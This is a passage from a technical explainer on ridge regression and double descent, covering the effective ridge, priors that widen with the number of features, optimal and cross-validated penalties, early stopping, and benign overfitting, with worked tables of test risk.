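Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) call κ the "renormalized ridge" in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*. Their printed solution has an extra factor of γ in the last term under the root and so does not satisfy the quadratic.

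At λ = 0, κ is 0 when γ is at most 1 and γ − 1 when γ is larger. With four features per example, κ is 3, so the fit with no penalty shrinks the signal as much on average as a penalty of 3 would with unlimited data. It keeps 1/(1 + κ) of the signal, or one quarter, which matches the share n/p from the projection argument. When γ is above 1, the residuals go to zero as λ does, so 1 + q grows without limit while λ(1 + q) approaches γ − 1.

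Bach also gives the test risk of ridge in terms of κ. With isotropic features it is

[r²κ²/(1 + κ)² + σ²D]/(1 − D), where D = γ/(1 + κ)²

At λ = 0 this reduces to the two formulas for the minimum-norm fit. The next table shows the effect of raising λ from 0 to 0.1, with r² = 4 and σ² = 1 as before. The best λ differs from row to row, so the last column shows the effect of one fixed penalty, not the best result ridge can achieve.

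| γ | κ | Share of signal kept | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 to 0.128 | 100% to 88.6% | 0.33 to 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.370 | 100% to 73.0% | infinite to 1.76 |
| 2 | 1 to 1.184 | 50% to 45.8% | 3.00 to 2.75 |
| 4 | 3 to 3.132 | 25% to 24.2% | 3.33 to 3.31 |
| 10 | 9 to 9.111 | 10% to 9.9% | 3.711 to 3.708 |

A penalty of 0.1 removes the peak at γ = 1, but at γ = 10 it changes the test risk by less than 0.1%.

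The rise in κ alone can be misleading, because it is about as large at γ = 1/4 as at γ = 4. A formula in *Double Descent in Quantum Kernel Ridge Regression* (2026), which uses the same equation for κ, gives a rise of 1/(1 − D) per unit of λ in the isotropic case. At λ = 0, D equals γ below the threshold and 1/γ above it, so the rate is 4/3 at both ratios. But the share of the signal kept depends on 1 + κ, so an increase of 0.13 matters much less when 1 + κ starts at 4 (γ = 4) than when it starts at 1 (γ = 1/4). At γ = 1 the rate at λ = 0 is infinite, and κ is close to √λ for small penalties. A penalty of 0.0001 then shrinks the signal about as much as a penalty of 0.01 would with unlimited data.

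An analyst can estimate κ from the training inputs alone, without knowing Σ. Bach shows that κ is the limit of 1/tr[(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹], which is the harmonic mean of s + λ over the n eigenvalues s of XXᵀ/n. These eigenvalues are the nonzero sample variances, together with n − p zeros if p is below n. A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest members, so adding 0.1 to each eigenvalue changes it little at γ = 4, where they all lie between 1 and 9, but a great deal at γ = 1, where some are almost zero. Atanasov and colleagues estimated κ this way in simulations with isotropic features and λ = 0.001, and their estimates agreed closely with the theory over 20 training sets.

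The formula for κ also gives the range of the sample variances. If s is a sample variance, a penalty of λ = −s makes the matrix XᵀX + nλI impossible to invert, so the formula should have no real solution there. At λ = −s, the expression under the square root is (γ − 1 − s)² − 4s, which is negative exactly when s lies between (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)².

The term "effective ridge" has another meaning in some papers. *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020) compares a model with finitely many random features to the kernel method it approximates, which corresponds to infinitely many. Its effective ridge measures the shrinkage due to the shortage of features, whereas κ here measures the shrinkage due to the shortage of examples. As λ goes to zero, the paper's effective ridge vanishes in the overparameterised regime and stays positive in the underparameterised one, the reverse of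 κ.

### A prior over functions that widens with p

In Bayesian terms, λ = σ²/(nτ²), so keeping λ fixed as p grows keeps the prior variance τ² of each coefficient fixed. The prior over functions still widens, because a prediction is a sum of p terms. For an input whose features have variance 1, the prior variance of the prediction is pτ². With n = 100, σ² = 1 and λ = 0.1, τ² is 0.1, and the prior standard deviation of a prediction is 1.6 with 25 features, 3.2 with 100, 6.3 with 400 and 10 with 1,000.

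The prior therefore implies a signal-to-noise ratio of pτ²/σ², which equals γ/λ. Statisticians often use the share of the label's variance that comes from the signal, known as R². Under the prior this share is

γ/(γ + λ)

which is also the factor by which ridge multiplies each label when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular. In the single-example case it is p/(p + λ). With 99 features and λ = 1, the prior attributes 99% of the label's variance to signal and 1% to noise, and the fit divides the observed label in the same proportion. A weak constraint on the fit and a prior assumption of almost noiseless data are the same thing here.

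*Bayesian Regression Using a Prior on the Model Fit* (2016) shows that, for standardised features with independent, zero-centred coefficients, the prior value of R² depends only on the sum of the coefficients' prior variances relative to σ². Many narrow priors can therefore give the same prior R² as a few wide ones.

When features are added one at a time, a check that compares each model only with the previous one would miss the widening of the prior on predictions. Riha, Lindgren and colleagues (2026), in *To select or not to select*, compare the prior distributions of predictions with d and d + 1 features using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For independent normal priors with a fixed variance, each step contributes about 1/(4d²), so the sum of the steps is finite even over infinitely many features. The prior variance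 of the predictions, dτ², still grows without limit.

Vehtari (2023), in *Student grades and variable selection with projpred*, shows the effect by predicting the mathematics grades of 407 Portuguese students from 26 standardised predictors. One model gave each coefficient a normal prior with standard deviation 2.5, a software default that Vehtari describes as weakly informative for a single coefficient. With 26 independent coefficients, the prior standard deviation of a prediction is 2.5√26, or 12.7, nearly four times the grades' standard deviation of 3.3. This prior strongly favours values of R² near 1.

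A second model divided a plausible total prior variance, 30% of the variance of the grades, among the predictors. If noise makes up about 80% of the variance of the grades, the corresponding ridge penalties are roughly 0.003 for the default prior and 0.17 for the divided one. Vehtari compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each student from a fit to all the others. The default prior scored 4.3 points below the best model on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 2.6, while the divided prior scored only 0.4 points below it.

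This is modest evidence, since Riha and colleagues treat differences of up to about 4 points as possibly indistinguishable. A small effect is expected here because, with the ratio γ at only 0.06, the data determine most of the fit whichever prior the analyst chooses.

### When the total signal stays fixed

Whether the prior becomes weaker as p grows depends on what stays fixed. If the total signal strength r² stays the same while more features share it, the matching prior variance is τ² = r²/p. Each coefficient then has a narrower prior as p grows, and the penalty becomes

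λ = σ²p/(nr²) = γ/SNR

In the single-example case, this means raising λ in proportion to p. If λ equals p, the prediction is p/(p + p), which is 0.5 with one, nine or 99 features, so adding features no longer weakens the penalty's effect.

With many isotropic features and an SNR of 4, the average shrinkage factor over the directions with data under the rescaled penalty is 0.61 at γ = 1, 0.76 at γ = 4 and 0.79 at γ = 10. It approaches 0.8, the share of the label's variance that is signal. Under the fixed penalty of 0.1, the factors are 0.73, 0.97 and 0.99, and they approach 1. The rescaled penalty offsets the data's growing spread along these directions, but the factor still rises somewhat past the threshold because the directions with little spread disappear.

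Dividing every feature by √p while keeping λ fixed has the same effect as multiplying λ by p. So whether a fixed penalty loses its effect as features are added also depends on how the analyst scales them.

Which version is realistic depends on the new features. If they measure something the model already includes, such as wave height at several nearby buoys, they share an existing signal and the total signal should stay roughly fixed. If each has an effect of its own, the total signal grows and a constant τ² is reasonable for a while, but not indefinitely, because the variance of the labels is finite. Vehtari makes this point with the piranha theorem, which rules out having many independent predictors that all have large coefficients.

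Rescaling all the coefficients together can also be a mistake. Riha and colleagues simulated randomised trials in which the analyst had separate prior knowledge about the treatment effect. A prior that tied the treatment coefficient to all the others predicted worse than one that left it independent, since the size of a drug's effect does not depend on how many patient characteristics are in the model.

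In simulations by Riha and colleagues, the largest model usually predicted at least as well as a smaller selected one when its prior kept the variance of predictions stable. They suggest that if dropping features improves the predictions, the analyst should first suspect the prior. One reason is that pτ² grows with the number of features when τ² is fixed. A larger model then has both more features and a wider prior over functions, and comparing it with a smaller model cannot separate the two effects.

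### Directions without data

When p exceeds n, there are also p − n directions in which the training inputs do not vary, and there the prior alone determines the choice among the exact fits. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) states as a theorem that, in Bayesian linear models, a dataset of size n can determine at most n parameters, and that in the remaining directions the posterior (the distribution of the coefficients given the data) is the same as the prior.

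In the earlier case of two examples with three features, the prediction depends on both the centre of the prior and its relative widths. With the prior centred on zero, the ridge fit approached (1, 1, 2), which predicts 2 for the new input (1, 1, 0). With the prior centred on (3, 3, 0), which is another exact fit, the limit is (3, 3, 0) and the prediction is 6. If the centre is zero but the prior variance for the third coefficient is four times that of the others, the limit is (1/3, 1/3, 8/3) and the prediction is 2/3. Multiplying all the prior variances by the same number changes none of these limits.

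The test risk formula shows how large the effect can be. Centring the prior at a point other than zero replaces r² in the formula with the squared distance between that point and the true coefficients. The next table uses r² = 4, σ² = 1 and λ = 0.1.

| Centre of the prior | Test risk at γ = 1/4 | Test risk at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway from zero to the true coefficients | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| Zero | 0.31 | 3.31 |
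| The exact opposite of the true coefficients | 0.50 | 12.31 |

At γ = 4, removing the penalty raises the risk only from 3.31 to 3.33, whereas moving the centre changes the risk by a factor of more than ten. At γ = 1/4, the worst centre in the table gives a risk 0.24 higher than the best, and this difference goes to zero as λ does. These results are consistent with the simulation in which Grosse reversed the centre and found that this did harm when there were few examples.

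A badly placed centre cannot be detected from the training error, since all three fits in the small example match both labels exactly. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, write the bias and variance of ridge at the training inputs as sums over the smaller of n and p directions. These sums exclude the directions without data, which affect predictions only at new inputs. For isotropic features with a fixed τ², the part of the prediction's variance that the data leave unchanged is (p − n)τ². With 100 examples and τ² = 0.1, this is 30 for 400 features and 90 for 1,000. With more features than examples, a prior can therefore have almost no effect on how closely the model fits the training labels and still account for most of the uncertainty about a new prediction.

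*Bayesian Double Descent* (Polson and Sokolov, 2025) attributes the second descent to the prior on the parameters within each model and describes it as a form of regularisation past the threshold. This can be true even though a fixed penalty's effect nearly disappears at γ = 10, because that effect disappears along directions with data, while the prior still favours exact fits with small coefficients.

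Polson and Sokolov use the minimum-norm rule to fit polynomials of degree 1 to 50 to 20 noisy observations of a sine curve. The test error peaks near degree 20 and falls again at high degrees. They conclude that over-parameterising yields a good model "for free", without a search for the best degree. The experiment as they describe it supports a weaker claim, that degree 50 does better than the interpolation threshold. They don't say that it does better than degree 5, which they call the classical optimum. The minimum-norm rule also amounts to a prior that centres every polynomial coefficient on zero with the same variance, so scaling the polynomials differently would select a different curve through the same 20 points.

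## What a well-chosen penalty does to the peak

With an SNR of 4, the fixed penalty of 0.1 used in the earlier tables is the best choice only when γ is 0.4. Adjusting λ to γ gives lower error at every other value of γ, and with isotropic features the resulting error curve has no peak.

### The penalty that matches the true coefficients

When the features are Gaussian and isotropic, the directions of the training cloud are random, so the squared true coefficient θ² averages r²/p in each of them. The expected error of ridge along a direction with sample variance s, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is then

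(λ²r²/p + sσ²/n)/(s + λ)²

and its derivative with respect to λ is

2s(λr²/p − σ²/n)/(s + λ)³

For positive s, the derivative is negative when λ is small and positive when λ is large. It is zero at

λ* = σ²p/(nr²) = σ²γ/r²

The best penalty does not depend on the sample variance s, so the same λ is best for directions with large and small sample variance. In directions with zero sample variance, λ does not affect the error.

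Dividing a fixed total signal evenly among the features, with τ² = r²/p, gave this same penalty. If the coefficients are independent draws from N(0, r²/p) and the noise is Gaussian, the ridge solution with λ* is the posterior mean, and no estimator has a lower expected squared error. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) use this argument in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* to find λ* without calculus. They add that the average risk of ridge depends only on the means and variances of the coefficients and the noise, so λ* remains the best ridge penalty when neither is Gaussian.

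Dicker (2016), in *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension*, proved that λ* is best for any fixed coefficient vector, not only for random coefficients, when the features are Gaussian and isotropic. Only the vector's length matters, because averaging over training sets that favour no direction has the same effect as averaging over the direction of β. Dicker also showed that when p is large, essentially no method has a lower worst-case risk over all vectors of a given length. A method designed for sparse signals can still do much better when most coefficients are zero.

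*High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction* (Dobriban and Wager, 2015) extended the formula to correlated features with unequal variances. In the limit of large n and p, λ* is still σ²γ/r² if the coefficients are random with equal variances. If the signal lies mainly along the directions in which the features vary most, the best penalty can be smaller, and sometimes zero or negative.

### The tuned curve

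At λ*, the expected error along a direction simplifies to

(σ²/n)/(s + λ*)

With the tuned penalty, a direction with no data adds r²/p to the error, the same as predicting zero there, and every direction with data adds less. This limit removes the peak, because without a penalty the error from directions with little data can grow without bound.

Adding up the directions for isotropic features gives a closed form, which Dobriban and Wager state with the label noise included. Without that noise, the tuned test risk is

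½[B − σ² + √((B − σ²)² + 4σ²r²)], where B = r²(1 − 1/γ)

It also equals r²κ/(1 + κ), which is the null risk times the average share of the signal that ridge removes. The table continues the example with r² = 4 and σ² = 1.

| γ | λ* | Share of signal kept | Tuned test risk | Test risk without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 82% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.225 | 65% | 1.40 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 61% | 1.56 | infinite |
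| 2 | 0.5 | 36% | 2.56 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 19% | 3.24 | 3.33 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 8% | 3.69 | 3.71 |

The tuned risk rises steadily towards the null risk of 4 as γ grows and never exceeds it. With the total signal fixed, it has no peak and therefore no second descent. Tuning reduces the risk most at the threshold and very little at γ = 10, where nearly all the error comes from directions without data.

The penalty doesn't have to be exact. At γ = 1, the risk is 1.56 with the best penalty λ*, 1.68 with half of λ*, and 1.67 with twice λ*.

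When the signal is strong, the benefit of tuning is concentrated in a narrower range around the threshold. With an SNR of 100 and σ² = 1, tuning lowers the risk from 1 to 0.98 at γ = 0.5, from infinity to 9.5 at γ = 1, and from 51 to 50.96 at γ = 2. Dobriban and Wager show that as the signal grows, the tuned risk levels off when γ is below 1, grows like the square root of the SNR at γ = 1, and grows in proportion to the SNR when γ is above 1. So even with the best penalty, how much of the signal can be learned changes at the threshold.

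Better predictions can also come with worse coefficient estimates. Dobriban and Wager prove that at γ = 1, with σ² = 1 and the best penalty, the squared error of the coefficients times the prediction error (label noise included) equals r². In the isotropic example these errors are 1.56 and 2.56, whose product is 4. Correlation between the features can reduce the prediction error, but it then increases the coefficient error by the same factor.

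### Adding examples

*Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with isotropic Gaussian features and the best penalty, an extra training example never raises the expected test risk. The theorem holds for every fixed coefficient vector, every noise level and every n and p.

The proof starts from the formula for the tuned risk. Writing g for a singular value of X, so that g² = ns, the tuned risk is the average over training sets of the sum of

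σ²/(g² + pσ²/r²)

over all p directions, with g = 0 for the empty ones. The second term in the denominator is nλ*, which does not depend on n. A new example adds a row to X. By the Cauchy interlacing theorem, each singular value of the enlarged matrix lies between two neighbouring singular values of the old one, so the largest is at least as large as the old largest, the second at least as large as the old second, and so on. Every term in the sum therefore falls or stays the same.

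The argument fails without a penalty, because a new example can turn an empty direction, which adds r²/p to the error on average, into a thin one, which adds σ²/g².

Nakkiran and colleagues also proved that the risk never rises as n grows if nλ is fixed at any value above the best one, and their calculation covers values down to half the best one. An analyst who has to guess the penalty is therefore safer guessing somewhat too high.

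The result does not extend to all data. One counterexample has two features, and each input has a 1 in one of them and a 0 in the other. With probability 0.98, the input uses the first feature and the label is exactly 1. Otherwise, it uses the second feature and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best linear predictor has coefficients (1, 0), so the linear model is correct, but only inputs that use the second feature have noisy labels.

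With one example, the best λ is 0.167 and the expected squared error is just under 8.157. With two, the best λ is 0.321 and the error is just over 8.179. Label noise accounts for 8 of each error, so the test risk rises from about 0.157 to 0.179. When the two examples use different features, the clean one needs a light penalty and the noisy one a heavy penalty, but ridge applies the same λ to both. Kasy states that with proper regularisation and tuning "there is no double descent". The theorem supports this for isotropic Gaussian data, but the claim is too strong as a general rule.

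### Adding features

To study model size, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the label depends on D isotropic Gaussian features, while the model is fit to only p random combinations of them. They prove that with the best penalty for each p, the expected test risk never rises as p grows. Each added combination recovers some signal that had been acting as noise. It also adds a column to X, so interlacing applies as before.

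The table shows roughly how large the effect is in the case from Belkin and colleagues with 100 features and 40 examples, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04. The values come from the large-sample formulas, under the assumption that p features capture p/100 of the signal.

| Features p | Best λ | Tuned test risk | Test risk without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.35 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 40 | 1.60 | 0.88 | infinite |
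| 70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The best penalty falls as features are added, because the model omits less of the signal, and omitted signal acts as noise. At p = 100 the tuned and unpenalised fits are almost equally good, so here the large model outperforms small ones with or without a penalty.

But a larger model is not always better when the penalty is tuned. Hastie and colleagues find that the tuned risk is lowest near γ = 1 when the early features carry more of the signal. In their example with missing signal m = (1 + γ)⁻², r² = 4 and σ² = 1, the minimum-norm fit had its lowest risk, 3.4, at γ = 3. By their formula, the tuned risk is 2.64 near γ = 0.95 and 3.13 at γ = 3. Tuning therefore moves the best model size close to γ = 1, where the unpenalised fit has its highest risk.

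The two results differ in how well the ridge prior fits the added features. In the first case, the features are random combinations that carry equal signal on average, which matches the prior. In the second, later features carry less signal than earlier ones, but ridge gives them all the same prior variance. As weak features are added, the single penalty has to shrink the strong features too much and the weak ones too little.

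Nakkiran and colleagues also ran experiments that their theorems don't cover. In a regression with 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, the unpenalised test risk peaked at about 15 examples and again at 30. With the best penalty for each number of examples, the average test risk over 5,000 trials fell steadily.

They then classified images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset, which has 10 classes and 784 pixels per image. Each feature was a random weighted sum of the pixels, with negative values set to zero, and they fitted a ridge regression to the class labels. They varied the number of examples with the number of features fixed at 500, and the number of features with the number of examples fixed at 500. In both cases, the classification error peaked under weak penalties but not under the best one.

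The last experiment used five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. The four convolutional layers had widths k, 2k, 4k and 8k, and k varied between networks. Each network trained for a million gradient steps with weight decay, which is a ridge penalty on its weights. The networks came from earlier work on deep double descent, and this setting shows a peak without added label noise. With the best weight decay at each size, the test error was "largely monotonic". No single value was best for all sizes, so a researcher who compares networks under one fixed weight decay could still see a peak that tuning each size separately would remove.

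### Correlated features and nonlinear targets

Nakkiran and colleagues conjectured that more data never hurts tuned ridge for Gaussian features with any covariance, but could not prove it. Patil and Du (2023) proved it in the limit of large n and p in *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization*. They showed that the tuned risk never falls as p/n rises if the SNR and the distribution of feature variances stay the same. Their result does not require Gaussian features or a linear true relationship. When the relationship is nonlinear, the signal in the SNR is the best linear approximation to the target, and the remainder counts as noise.

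There is no simple formula for the tuned risk with general features, so Patil and Du took an indirect route. Suppose an analyst draws many random subsets of k training examples, computes the minimum-norm fit to each, and averages the coefficients. They prove that this average behaves like a single ridge fit to all n examples with a suitable λ. For isotropic features and k below p, their equations give

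λ = (p/k − 1)(1 − k/n)

With 100 features and 100 examples, averaging fits to subsets of 61 examples corresponds to λ = 0.25, the best penalty at an SNR of 4. Each fit has 1.64 features per example, well past the threshold of one, and averaging the fits removes much of the remaining noise.

The risk of the averaged fit is easier to analyse. For fixed p/k, it rises with p/n. A higher p/n also leaves fewer subset sizes k to choose from, because k cannot exceed n. The lowest risk over all subset sizes therefore rises with p/n, and so does the lowest risk of ridge, which is equal to it.

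This is consistent with the finding that larger models can do better. Patil and Du hold the signal and noise fixed as p/n changes, as in the first table, whereas in the random-combination model each new feature recovers missing signal. Their theorem leaves the original conjecture open for finite n and p.

### Choosing λ from the data

An analyst rarely knows r² or σ², so λ has to be chosen using the data. Leave-one-out cross-validation selects the λ with the lowest average squared error on the left-out examples. Training error can't be used to choose λ because it is always lowest at λ = 0.

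For ridge this does not require n separate fits. Let S = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that turns the labels into fitted values. The error on example i when it is left out is

(training residual of i)/(1 − Sᵢᵢ)

The denominator corrects for the example's influence on its own fitted value. The reciprocal of the denominator is the factor 1 + q from the derivation of κ. Generalised cross-validation replaces each Sᵢᵢ with the average of all the Sᵢᵢ, so every example gets the same correction.

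When p exceeds n and λ goes to zero, the residual and the denominator both go to zero, but their ratio has a limit. Hastie and colleagues give it as

[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

For the two examples (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with the label 3, the leave-one-out error is 1/(2/3) = 1.5. Fitting the second example alone confirms this, since the minimum-norm fit is (0, 1.5, 1.5), which predicts 1.5 for the first example, 1.5 below its label. A model with zero training error therefore still has informative leave-one-out errors.

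Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic features with random coefficients, the leave-one-out error converges to the true prediction error on both sides of the threshold. The convergence is uniform over any range of λ that excludes zero, so the penalty that minimises the leave-one-out error has the same limiting risk as λ*. The same holds for generalised cross-validation. In large samples, one can therefore attain the tuned risks in the first table without knowing the SNR.

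*Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) extended the guarantee to regressions whose true function is not exactly linear. The proof requires the average squared departure from linearity to shrink to zero as the sample grows, and the candidate penalties can include zero and some negative values. The next table gives average prediction errors, including the noise variance of 1, from Shinkyu's simulations of a linear target with 100 examples and correlated features.

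| γ | Best λ in hindsight | Generalised cross-validation | Leave-one-out | Minimum-norm fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 11.67 |
| 1.1 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 11.05 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Both methods give errors close to that of the best λ, except just past the threshold, where their errors are 7% to 10% higher. With a mildly nonlinear target at γ = 0.9, generalised cross-validation had an error of 1.67, compared with 1.65 for the best λ and 14.49 for the minimum-norm fit. The largest feature variance grows with p in these simulations, which the theorem does not allow, so the results suggest that the method works somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions. This growth also explains why the tuned error can fall past γ = 1 without contradicting Patil and Du, who also assume bounded variances.

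Another approach is to estimate the signal and noise and calculate λ from them. For a given set of training inputs, Timmermans and Alvarez show that the λ with the lowest error at those inputs satisfies

λ = (σ²/n)/(weighted average of θ² over the directions with data)

The weights, s²/(s + λ)³, depend on λ, so the procedure starts with a guess for λ, calculates the right-hand side to update it, and repeats until λ settles. This provably converges when the noise is small enough. If θ² is r²/p in every direction, the first step gives λ*.

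In practice, σ² and θ have to be estimated from a preliminary ridge fit, and when p is at least n, estimating σ² also requires two-fold cross-validation. Timmermans and Alvarez tested the method on synthetic data with p/n = 0.9, unequal feature variances, σ² = 1 and coefficient vectors of length 1. The formula gives λ* = 0.9 in this case, and the median best penalty was about 0.9 with both 100 and 500 examples.

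With 500 examples, the median prediction error was about 1.23 for the iterative method and 1.17 for the best penalty. Putting estimates of r² and σ² directly into the formula for λ* gave 1.55, because the preliminary fit had a coefficient length of about 5.4 instead of 1. This made the signal look far too strong, so the resulting penalty was far too small. The default in the software library scikit-learn is a penalty of 1 with the squared errors summed rather than averaged, which is equivalent to λ = 0.002 here and gave an error of about 2.5.

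With only 20 examples, the shortcut did slightly better than the iterative method. Timmermans and Alvarez did not compare their method with leave-one-out or generalised cross-validation, so the experiments do not show an advantage over the standard ways of choosing λ.

### Early stopping

An analyst can get much the same effect without a penalty by stopping gradient descent early. Starting from zero, the coefficients along wide directions approach their least-squares values quickly, and those along thin directions slowly. Let t be the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for gradient steps on half the training error. With very small steps, Ali and colleagues show that the fit at time t multiplies the least-squares coefficient along a direction by

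1 − e^(−ts)

where ridge would multiply it by s/(s + λ). The two factors are similar if λ = 1/t. At t = 4 and λ = 0.25, early stopping keeps 98% of the coefficient along a direction with s = 1, and ridge keeps 80%. Along a thin direction with s = 0.01, both keep about 4%.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with this matching of t and λ, the squared error of the early-stopped coefficients is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every t, for any features. If the true coefficients are random with equal variances and each method uses its best setting, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22. The same bounds hold for prediction error at new inputs.

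Double descent in linear regression requires a model "trained to completion", as Kasy puts it. In the example with an SNR of 4, the bound implies that stopping gradient descent at the right time gives a test risk of no more than about 1.9 at γ = 1. If gradient descent continues, it converges to the minimum-norm fit, whose expected risk at γ = 1 is infinite.

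## Unequal features and the case for a zero or negative penalty

The formula λ* = σ²γ/r² always gives a positive penalty, but it assumes that the signal is not concentrated in the directions in which the features vary most. Many datasets have a few high-variance features that carry most of the signal, along with thousands of low-variance ones. The low-variance features then shrink the coefficients of the high-variance ones even when λ is zero, sometimes by more than is good for prediction.

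### Weak features as a penalty

Split the feature table X into X₁, which holds k strong features, and X₂, which holds q weak ones. The ridge solution has an equivalent form that uses XXᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs:

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y, where XXᵀ = X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ

Like isotropic inputs when p is far above n, the weak parts of the inputs have nearly equal squared lengths and are almost perpendicular to one another. The diagonal entries of X₂X₂ᵀ are therefore close to T, the total variance of the weak features, and the other entries are small. With 20,000 independent weak features of variance 0.0025, the diagonal entries are about 50 and the others are typically about 0.35 in size. The weak features therefore add roughly T times the identity matrix to XXᵀ, just as ridge adds nλ times the identity. The coefficients of the strong features come out close to

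X₁ᵀ(X₁X₁ᵀ + n(λ + T/n)I)⁻¹y

which is a ridge fit to the strong features alone with a penalty of λ + T/n. With 100 examples, the 20,000 weak features act like a penalty of 0.5.

The approximation is worse when there are fewer weak features. The eigenvalues of X₂X₂ᵀ lie between about 43 and 57 for 20,000 weak features, but between 1.2 and 4.3 for 1,000. The effective ridge κ, which measures the average shrinkage of the signal, takes this spread into account. If the strong features have variance 1 and the weak ones variance v, κ at λ = 0 solves

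k/(1 + κ) + qv/(v + κ) = n

If the signal lies entirely in the strong features, the test risk formula for isotropic features applies with D replaced by [k/(1 + κ)² + qv²/(v + κ)²]/n. The next table uses ten strong features and 100 examples, with v = 0.0025, r² = 4, σ² = 1 and no explicit penalty.

| Weak features | T/n | Share of signal kept | Test risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.111 |
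| 90 | 0.002 | 100% | infinite |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 0.217 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.156 |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 65% | 0.556 |

With 90 weak features, p equals n and the risk is at its peak. With 4,000 weak features, the model fits every noisy label exactly but still has a risk of 0.156, compared with a null risk of 4. If all 4,010 features had variance 1, the risk would be 3.93.

The model fits the noise in the 100 labels by giving each of the 4,000 weak features a small coefficient. The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to the weak parts of the training inputs, so these coefficients have little effect on the prediction for that input and add only about nσ²/q, or 0.025, to the test risk.

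With 20,000 weak features, the memorised noise matters even less, but the fit loses a third of the signal to shrinkage. Ullah and Welsh (2024) examine this excess shrinkage in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* by adding irrelevant features with the same variance as the relevant ones. As the number of irrelevant features grows, all the coefficients shrink towards zero and the test error approaches that of predicting zero. In their simulations with 50 examples, the best model was in the second descent when 75 features were relevant, but a small model was better when only 25 were. They conclude that fitting noise is not always harmless.

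### Many noisy readings of a few hidden variables

Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which each feature is a noisy reading of the same few hidden variables. In the surfing example, thousands of buoys could record the same swell, each with its own errors. The label is θ·z plus noise, where z contains the d hidden variables. Feature j is wⱼ·z plus a reading error of variance 1, where wⱼ is a fixed vector of length 1. If these vectors are spread evenly, the features have variance 1 + p/d in d directions and variance 1 in the rest. The true coefficients lie entirely in the d high-variance directions.

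In this model, the risk of the minimum-norm fit falls steadily as p grows beyond n. Each new feature is another measurement of the hidden variables, so the measurement errors average out. The next table shows results from the κ formula for 20 hidden variables and 400 examples, with θ of length 1 and label noise of variance 0.01. Risk is measured against the best linear prediction from the features.

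| Features p | Test risk at λ = 0 | Best λ, if λ can't be negative | Test risk at that λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.037 | 1.4 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 0.0080 | 1.2 | 0.0070 |
| 8,000 | 0.0037 | 0 | 0.0037 |

Hastie and colleagues find the same pattern in their plots. When p is large enough, the best λ tends to zero even though the labels are noisy.

This happens because the reading errors act as a penalty of about p/n. The wide directions have variance of about p/d, so relative to them the penalty is d/n, or 0.05, regardless of p. For large p, the minimum-norm fit therefore behaves like a ridge regression on the hidden variables with a penalty of 0.05. The best penalty for that regression is σ²d/(nr²), which is 0.0005 here. The reading errors already shrink the fit too much, so adding a positive λ makes it worse. For very large p, they shrink it too much whenever the label noise has less variance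 than the signal.

The idea that noise in the features acts like a ridge penalty is older than the work on double descent. Hastie and colleagues trace it to Webb in 1994 and Bishop in 1995.

### Benign overfitting

The weak features can make exact fits nearly harmless, but only under certain conditions. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) work out when the minimum-norm fit can match noisy labels exactly and still approach the best possible accuracy as n grows, which they call benign overfitting.

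Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the true variances of the features along their principal directions. Bartlett and colleagues set aside the k widest directions and define two effective ranks for the remaining ones, the tail:

r_k = (sum of vᵢ for i > k)/v_{k+1}

R_k = (sum of vᵢ for i > k)²/(sum of vᵢ² for i > k)

The ranks r_k and R_k both equal the number of directions in the tail when all the tail variances are equal, and both are smaller otherwise. r_k is never larger than R_k.

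The rank r_k determines where the tail begins. When r_k is much larger than n, no single direction dominates the tail, and the tail's contribution to XXᵀ has eigenvalues of similar size in every direction, as a ridge penalty would. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the noise then adds

σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*})

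to the risk. The term k*/n is the usual cost of estimating k* coefficients, and n/R_{k*} is the cost of memorising the noise in the tail. If k* is not a small fraction of n, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ².

The rank R_k measures how thinly the tail spreads the memorised noise. In the example with ten strong features, the test risk is 0.217 when 1,000 weak features have a total variance of 2.5. Spreading the same total variance over 5,000 features lowers the risk to 0.128, and spreading it over 100,000 lowers it to 0.109, close to the 0.108 of tuned ridge on the ten strong features alone. *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition* (Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco, 2021) also shows that adding noisy features can match tuned ridge on the strong ones.

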